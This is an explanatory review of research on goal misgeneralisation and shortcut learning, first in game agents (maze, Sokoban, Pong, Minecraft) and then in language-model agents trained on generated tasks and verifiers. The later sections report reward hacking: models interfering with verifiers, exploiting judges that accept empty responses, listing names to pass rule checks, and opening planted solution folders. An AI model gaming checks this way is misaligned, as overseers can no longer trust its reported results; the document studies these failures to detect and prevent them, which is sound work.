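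Reading a plan could warn a tester that a mouse is about to run past the cheese, but it would not necessarily explain why. The 2024 study could not determine whether or where the Sokoban network represented the value of a plan, and found little evidence that it compared alternatives. If the cheese is in the corner, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking one also have the same plan, so a tester could not use it to tell them apart.

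A probe's training data can have the same flaw as the agent's. If a tester trains a probe to find the cheese using only mazes with the cheese in the corner, the probe may learn to read the corner's position instead. Like the agent, the probe needs training mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

### Redirecting the mouse

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, intervened on a mouse known to have learned a partly wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Its choice depended partly on distance. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork, the researchers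 could correctly predict in 82.4 per cent of cases whether the mouse would reach the cheese. A single label such as "corner-seeking" would therefore have described this mouse badly.

About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels were active where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, researchers replaced their activity with activity from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The difference shows that the channels affect the mouse's choice mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

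They could also redirect the mouse by changing one of the 32,768 numbers in that layer. Setting the number for a given position to a high value often made the mouse go there and ignore the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still. As with the buzzsaws, the network also tracked the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

The mouse was also easier to redirect when the edit put the imaginary cheese near its usual path towards the top right corner. In one example, activity from a maze with cheese near that corner drew the mouse to the imaginary cheese, but activity from a maze with cheese far from the corner did not.

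Suppose a tester had tried the intervention only with cheese positions from training. The mouse would have followed the imaginary cheese around the top right region, and the tester might have concluded that it seeks cheese. That would be true in those mazes, and the network would be using the channels, but the tester would have missed that the mouse often ignores distant cheese. An intervention can show that a variable matters in the situations tested, but the network may give it less weight, or none, in others.

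The Sokoban network was trained on 10 by 10 boards, where the mechanism that extends its plans from square to square works well. On a 40 by 40 board, longer paths were not stable until Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the mechanism's connections by a factor of 1.4. The agent then solved the level. Knowing the mechanism made this repair possible, but studying the network only on small boards would not have shown that the repair was needed.

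Editing the network can be useful when a generator cannot move the cheese, because the tester can instead change the network's record of where the cheese is. The tester first has to find the channels that hold this record, which is much easier if they already have some mazes with the cheese in different places.

### Policies that people can read

If a policy is a decision tree, a tester can show that it does not use a variable by reading the tree, without an intervention. A variable that appears in none of the tree's tests cannot affect the action, on training levels or any others.

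SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. A neural network predicts returns during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes a test in DistShift, a small grid world where the agent must get around lava to reach a goal. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training.

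The agent solved the task consistently, but its decision tree contained essentially two rules, which were to keep an empty square on the left (in effect, follow the wall) and to avoid stepping into lava. Neither rule refers to the goal, which the agent reached only because the wall led there. When Marton moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from its tree. After the agent was trained with random positions, its new tree included a test for the goal, and it solved the changed levels.

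Neural networks trained on the original task also got stuck. Their average return was 0.951, compared with 0.939 for the tree, so neither score showed the fault. The tester could see the fault in the tree before building any new levels, but had to notice that a rule was missing, which is easy with two rules and much harder with a large tree.

Many readable policies are copies of a neural network and may not behave like the original. In a pendulum-balancing task, where returns closer to zero are better, Marton's neural networks averaged −191. Trees copied from such networks averaged −1,251 when limited to five levels of tests and −854 with eight, so reading those trees would be a poor way to learn about the networks. SYMPOL's trees, which are not copies, averaged −323.

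The readable agents that revealed the shortcut in Pong, called concept bottleneck agents, also use copied trees. Delfosse and colleagues train a small neural network, then copy its behaviour into a tree. After reading the Pong tree, they found that the vertical positions of the opponent's paddle and the ball had a correlation above 0.99. They suggest that the agent relied on the paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen. The tree was evidence about the readable agent only, so they had to test ordinary networks separately.

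These agents scored at least as well as ordinary ones in nine Atari games, but the researchers helped them by removing concepts they thought unimportant and, in some games, adding rewards. Someone must also decide in advance which concepts the agent may use. A cue missing from that list can't mislead the agent, but an ordinary network trained on the same game might still rely on it.

### Modelling the game instead

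Another way to look for shortcuts is to work out which regularities in the game are causal. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) presents COMET, which extracts a game's rules from recorded play. It matches objects on the screen to values in the game's memory, then searches for simple equations that describe how those values change. For instance, it might find that a ball's height changes at each step by the value in another memory cell. A language model would then label that cell as the ball's vertical speed.

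The tester could compare these rules with the correlations in the agent's training data. In Pong, for example, the opponent's height would be a candidate shortcut because it doesn't cause the ball to move. COMET does not examine the agent's network, so it can't show whether the agent uses the shortcut.

COMET can also confuse correlation with cause. In Pong, it treated the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed, because the two match at almost every step. The search selected this false rule because the real one, that the opponent moves towards the ball's height, is more complicated. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory and checking whether the rule still holds, but COMET does not yet do this automatically.

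### What inspection costs

Most of these methods need little computing. The main requirements are people's time and, for some methods, access to the simulator. The size given for the CoinRun network is an estimate based on its list of layers.

| Method | Where researchers have shown it | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance maps from a hidden layer | CoinRun, about 0.4 million parameters | Ten gradient calculations per frame, and people to interpret the features |
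| Probes and interventions | Sokoban, 1.29 million parameters | Thousands of recorded episodes, and a good guess about what to look for |
| Editing channels | Mazes, 3.5 million parameters | Looking through 128 channels by eye |
| Concept bottlenecks | Nine Atari games | An object detector and a list of concepts; training took 7.5 hours on average, against 10.8 for ordinary agents |
| COMET | Pong and Freeway | Access to the game's memory, and about 8,000 recorded steps per game |
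| SYMPOL | Small control tasks and grid worlds, with trees of about 50 nodes on the control tasks | Under 30 seconds per million training steps, but lower scores on some tasks |

Importance maps can take more computation when they are made by covering part of the screen and measuring how the output changes. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018) reports that one such method runs the network hundreds of times for a single frame.

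Readable trees can also perform worse than ordinary networks. In a simulated moon landing, SYMPOL averaged −57, while an ordinary network averaged 241. Marton notes that the method has trouble with images and with trees more than ten levels deep, so it could not simply replace the networks that play CoinRun.

There is less evidence from larger agents. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) examined VPT, a large agent that plays Minecraft from images, and found that it mistook a villager for a tree trunk and punched the villager to death. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, although the agent could also have been correctly trying to collect wood and misidentified the villager.

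It is also unclear how far the detailed findings apply to other networks. The 2025 Sokoban study found similar plan channels in four more networks trained from different random seeds, but these all had the same design and played the same game. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which followed up the maze study with a five-layer network in the game Heist, calls replication in other environments and designs "the most critical target for future work".

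## Do language-model agents learn false lessons from generated tasks?

An agent built on a language model acts by writing text, some of which calls tools such as a web search or a Python interpreter. Training one by reinforcement learning takes thousands of tasks, each with something for the agent to act on and a verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether the agent has completed the task. Researchers now often generate all of this automatically. Agents trained this way can learn to rely on irrelevant cues, as game agents do. They can also learn false lessons from tasks that nobody could complete and from verifiers that accept bad work.

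### How researchers generate the tasks

A survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, divides the methods into two kinds. In symbolic synthesis, code determines what happens when the agent acts, while in neural synthesis, a trained model simulates it. The survey also covers systems that adjust task difficulty to the agent's progress, as automatic curricula do in games.

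Agent World Model (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*) is symbolic, although a language model writes the code. The language model starts from 100 popular domain names, describes 1,000 services, such as an online shop, and writes ten tasks for each. It then designs a database that makes those tasks possible, fills it with invented records, and writes the tools that let the agent read and change them. An environment has about 35 tools on average. If a piece of code fails to run, the pipeline returns the error message to the language model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the code.

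The verifier has two parts. Code compares the database before and after the agent's attempt, and a language model then makes the final decision from this comparison and the record of the attempt. The agent receives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0.1 for a partly completed one. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt and brings a penalty of 1. On a benchmark of tool calls, an agent with 8 billion parameters scored 65.9 after training with the two-part verifier, 60.0 with the code alone and 55.5 with the language model alone.

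*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks without a language model. It uses rules to create a world of fictional people, write an article about each person from a template, and compose questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The agent has to search the articles for the answer. A logic program works out the correct answers, so the verifier need not rely on a model's judgement.

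### An irrelevant label and a needless search

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model two tools, web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematical questions, which usually call for Python. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to every question in one of the two groups.

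They tried three cues on the factual questions: a label that looked like an entry from a web index, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of them indicates whether a question requires a search.

The researchers then ran a counterfactual test like those used on game agents. They gave the trained model each mathematical question twice, once with the cue and once without. Some questions came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and others from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems the model had not trained on. The table shows how often the model searched, in per cent.

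| Cue used in training | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7 | 22.6 | 0.9 | 40.1 |
| Answer tags | 1.7 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 9.5 |
| Reference tag | 1.8 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 21.3 |

The largest increase in searching was 39.2 percentage points. For models trained on the same questions without cues, adding a cue at test time raised searching by at most 1.8 points. The models must therefore have learned the effect in training, since the wording of the cues does not explain it.

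Accuracy could have hidden the needless searches, since the model answered 83.0 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly with the web-index label and 84.4 per cent without it. The reward in training depended only on the final answer, so a model that searched needlessly, ignored the result and answered correctly lost no reward.

The effect appeared even when the cue only partly predicted the tool. When 80 per cent of the training questions with answer tags were factual and the rest mathematical, the tags still increased searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points. At 70 per cent, the tags made no difference. Yang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

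To remove the effect, the researchers deducted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each needless tool call, so a correct answer after one needless search earned 0.5 instead of 1. A small language model judged whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. With this penalty, the cues increased searching by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy in mathematics held up. The method doesn't require the designer to know what the misleading cue is. However, the researchers report results only on mathematical questions, where the agent should never search, so an agent that had stopped searching altogether would have done just as well.

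### Does skill with a tool create the shortcut?

Yang and colleagues also attached code-like cues, such as the header of a programming notebook, to the mathematical questions. They checked whether these cues made the model use Python on factual questions. Python use rose by about 5 points at most, and it rose by similar amounts in models trained without cues.

The researchers' explanation is that the agent links a cue to a tool only if it has learned to use that tool reliably. On test questions without a cue, training raised accuracy on the factual search task from 25 to 55 per cent but left accuracy on the mathematical task, DeepMath, at 56 to 58 per cent.

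When the cues were swapped, code-like cues on the factual questions increased needless searching by at most 3.5 points, and search-like cues on the mathematical questions did not meaningfully increase Python use. Learning to search therefore produced a strong shortcut only when the cue suggested searching.

This design can't show that competence is the cause, because the researchers never varied competence separately from the task. The two groups differed in the tool, the kind of question and how much the agent had left to learn. By the end of training, the agent was about equally accurate on both kinds of question, so what mattered may be how much it improved. If calling Python rarely changed whether the answer was right, training would probably have done little to strengthen the habit of calling it or any link between that habit and a cue.

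A better test would stop training on the factual questions at several points and measure the effect of the cue at each one. Another would use mathematical problems that the agent can learn to solve with Python. The existing evidence comes from one fairly small model, trained for 30 steps with one random seed per run.

### Tasks that nobody can complete

The questions in that experiment were sound, but the agent learned the false lesson because of how the cue was distributed among them. Generated tasks can also be broken. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 websites that language models had generated for training web agents and found that only 48.6 per cent of the tasks could be completed.

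The average site had 12.4 defects, including broken links, placeholder text and pages that contradicted each other. Missing buttons and steps were less common but the most likely to make a task impossible. The researchers built a system that checks and repairs each site before training, which raised the share of feasible tasks to 94.8 per cent. They report that training on the repaired sites also improved the agents, including their results on outside benchmarks.

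The harm an impossible task does depends on the training method. Many of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If every attempt at an impossible task scores zero, they all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the task and the only harm is wasted computing time.

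Inconsistent tasks can do more damage. Suppose a shop's page shows one price, its database holds another, and the verifier checks the agent's answer against the database. An agent that reads the page correctly will fail, and training will reinforce any guess that happens to match the database.

Agent World Model's environments also contain many bugs. Two language models reviewed 100 of them and found bugs in 74 and 83 per cent, although they judged that bugs blocked only 14.0 and 11.5 per cent of tasks. Each of three agents never solved 24 to 28 per cent of its training tasks. Some of those tasks may be impossible and others just difficult, and the success rate alone does not distinguish them.

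### Verifiers that accept bad work

A feasible task can still have a verifier that gives full marks to an agent that hasn't done it. Training on such a task encourages reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the reward itself is wrong.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They asked three leading models to earn full marks without doing the work, and hid the verifiers' code from them. A language model reviewed the attempts, with some human checking. The three models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22 per cent. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they succeeded on 47 of 89. Broadly, they either interfered with the check or produced something that passed it without completing the task.

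The models were told to cheat, so the 22 per cent figure measures how many verifiers had a flaw these models could find. This may differ from how often an agent would exploit a flaw in ordinary training. The true share of flawed verifiers could be higher, since the models may have missed some flaws.

Many tasks had several flaws, so fixing one often left others in place. Zeng and colleagues therefore moved the verifier into a workspace that the agent can't reach, then repeatedly had one language model attack it and another repair it. Before accepting a repair, they checked that legitimate solutions still passed.

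They tested the repairs on 102 tasks with Claude Opus 5, a stronger model than the one that made them. Without hints, the share of its attempts at cheating that succeeded fell from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. When it could read the verifier's code, the rate fell from 99.3 to 63.1 per cent. Its success rate when solving the tasks honestly hardly changed, going from 93.1 to 91.2 per cent.

The researchers also tried a single repair based on up to 15 known attacks, without checking that honest solutions still passed. The repair left the cheating rate at 72.5 per cent for a model that could read the code, and reduced honest success to 83.0 per cent. As with the repaired Go programs, searching for attacks again after each repair worked better than relying on a list of old failures.

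### Checking a verifier before training

One simple check is to give the verifier wrong answers and count how many it accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses this check on verifiers with deliberate bugs, which accepted 83 per cent of wrong answers in mathematics, 87 per cent of wrong tool calls and 56 per cent of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none of the same cases. The check can therefore find known kinds of bug, but these figures don't measure how common such bugs are in practice.

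Ray also tested an open-source checker for mathematical answers, which accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray had classed as wrong. All ten mentioned the correct value but did not present it as a final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the task's rules. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 and still accepted all 40 correct responses, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, while the first could read 90.

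A third checker, for tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong responses because it could not read any of them. Anyone testing a checker should therefore include correct answers and count unreadable responses separately.

Finding a flaw does not tell the designer whether a model will exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that are themselves language models and that sometimes accept an empty response, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". A model can learn to exploit such a flaw only if it sometimes produces the response and the judge accepts it. The researchers call the product of the two rates the flaw's exposure:

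exposure = rate at which the model produces the response × rate at which the judge accepts it

Their training runs used 256 responses per step. Suppose the judge accepts one kind of empty response 90 per cent of the time, but the model produces it only 0.4 per cent of the time. The judge would then reward about 0.9 of these responses per step (256 × 0.004 × 0.9). If it accepts a second kind 60 per cent of the time, and the model produces that kind 2 per cent of the time, it would reward about 3.1 per step. The model should therefore exploit the second flaw first, although a test of the judge alone would rank the first as worse.

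The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In six further runs, the researchers chose pairs of flaws for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited flaw in all six.

A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge marked 97.9 per cent of the model's own answers correctly and another marked 93.3 per cent correctly (both figures weight right and wrong answers equally). In the runs on hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge with all three random seeds and the less accurate one with only one.

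The model in these runs was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had added the empty responses to its earlier training. Without that addition, it almost never produced them, and no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which flaw a model will exploit first than of whether it will exploit one at all. A model's habits also change during training, and in several runs a flaw with lower initial exposure later overtook the first.

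Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO helps to explain why. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight attempts in a group, each accepted attempt gets a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

When rewards are normalised within a group of eight attempts, an accepted attempt has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the judge accepts, and about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. An exploit on a hard problem is often the only accepted attempt in its group, so training strengthens it much more than an exploit on an easier problem.

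### Checking the model after training

After a model has trained against a flawed verifier, a tester can check whether its answers still work on an equivalent problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles in which a model is shown several trains and has to find a rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. A verifier that checks only whether the answer labels each train correctly will accept such a list.

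The researchers' test renames the trains and cars, then checks the same answer again. A rule about red cars still passes, but a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one is a shortcut. The tester needs only the model's answer, so the test also works on models whose internal workings are secret.

GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, produced no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models tested, 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 from the harder half. Models not trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier produced none, but they also differed from the others in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that such training causes shortcuts.

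Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same model and changed only the verifier. The copy trained with the original verifier increasingly relied on shortcuts, while the copy whose verifier also renamed the objects hardly used them. A test that exposes a shortcut can therefore also serve as the training reward that prevents it, though the study covers only one kind of puzzle.

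Another check is to plant a flaw and record whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this in text games by adding files that a player shouldn't use, such as a hidden solution. The software logs every use, so nobody has to judge the model's intentions from its text. The 12 models tested used the planted flaws in an average of 17.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 3.8 per cent for one kind of flaw to 34.8 per cent for another.

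In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks. They put each task's solution and tests in a folder the agent could open, and ran five models with five levels of instruction, for a total of 2,225 runs. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each of two models opened the files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
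|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 47.7 |
| Avoid any vulnerability in the environment | 15.9 | 59.8 |
| Don't read this folder | 0.0 | 16.3 |

The general warning is the most realistic case because designers usually don't know which flaws exist. It reduced the rate for every model except Gemini.

The log covers only the flaws that the researchers planted, so the true rate of cheating could be higher. But opening a file is not always deceptive. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use, which weakens this behavioural evidence. The planted folder could have raised that suspicion, because it contained a note describing its files as the solutions and tests for benchmark tasks.

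The rate at which models exploit flaws also varies greatly between tests. Four of these models exploited flaws in 78 to 100 per cent of tasks on one other benchmark and in at most 2 per cent on another. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the planted-folder test and the lowest on the first of those benchmarks. A low rate for one kind of flaw is therefore weak evidence that a model's rate will be low for others.

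Checks made before training take fewer resources and can prevent a bad lesson, but their results depend on which wrong answers the tester tries. Checks on the trained model show what it does, but by then it may have learned the shortcut. None of the four checks would necessarily have detected the needless searches, because those agents often answered sound questions correctly. Detecting them requires a record of tool calls and a paired test of the cue.

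All the studies that measured difficulty found more exploitation on harder tasks. An automatic curriculum often sets harder tasks as the agent improves, so verifiers for those tasks need the most careful checking. However, none of these studies trained a model on an automatic curriculum, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Training that transfers

Two of the generated collections provide substantial evidence that agents do not learn mostly false lessons from generated tasks. If they did, they should do badly on tasks from elsewhere. The table shows scores before and after training for one model from each study. The first two benchmarks use F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer.

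| Training environments | Outside benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional worlds | HotpotQA, questions about Wikipedia | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| Fictional worlds | FRAMES, harder search questions | 16.2 | 35.4 |
| Agent World Model | BFCLv3, tool calls | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| Agent World Model | τ²-bench, customer service | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| Agent World Model | MCP-Universe, real online tools | 6.7 | 11.2 |

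The fictional worlds share no facts with the real one, so Kabra and colleagues' agents could not have gained by memorising answers. All four models they trained improved on all six benchmarks. Some of the models started with very low scores, so part of the gain may come from simply learning how to use the search tool and format an answer.

Training in fictional worlds also avoided one false lesson that training on real questions encouraged. The researchers used two versions of a benchmark, one with real names and facts and one with invented replacements. Before training, the smallest Qwen model scored 8 points higher on the real version, presumably because it remembered some of the answers. Training on real questions increased this gap to 11 points, and training in the fictional worlds eliminated it. Training on real questions still gave better results on benchmarks built from the same 2018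 edition of Wikipedia, averaging 56.7 compared with 52.2.

Agents could also learn a shortcut from the fictional worlds. Kabra and colleagues added questions with extra conditions, such as asking for a friend whose hobby is reading. Agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool, because a rare hobby was often enough to find the right article. They stopped breaking questions into steps, and their results on real benchmarks got worse. The questions and the verifier were correct, but the generator had produced questions that agents could answer without breaking them into steps.

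Wang and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Their 8-billion-parameter agent's score for recognising when it should not call a tool fell from 76.4 to 70.8. They suggest that their format reward always encouraged tool use and penalised refusing. Training on only 10 environments severely damaged performance on the outside benchmarks, while training on 100 improved it substantially and training on 526 improved it further.

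In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. The smaller model gained about 51 points on average in the environment it was trained in, and the larger one gained about 41. In the other four environments, the average gains were only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

Transfer was best between similar tasks. Training the larger model to answer questions with a search engine raised its score in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 28.6 to 47.1. Training it in BabyAI, a grid world, instead lowered the score from 28.6 to 10.3.

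Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to BabyAI's listing of the available actions at every step. They believe the agent came to depend on the list and then struggled to choose valid actions without it. That would be an example of learning an irrelevant regularity, but they did not test the explanation by removing the list. The smaller model's WebShop score instead rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training. Training both models in BabyAI with the list hidden in some episodes would show whether the list caused the larger model's failure.
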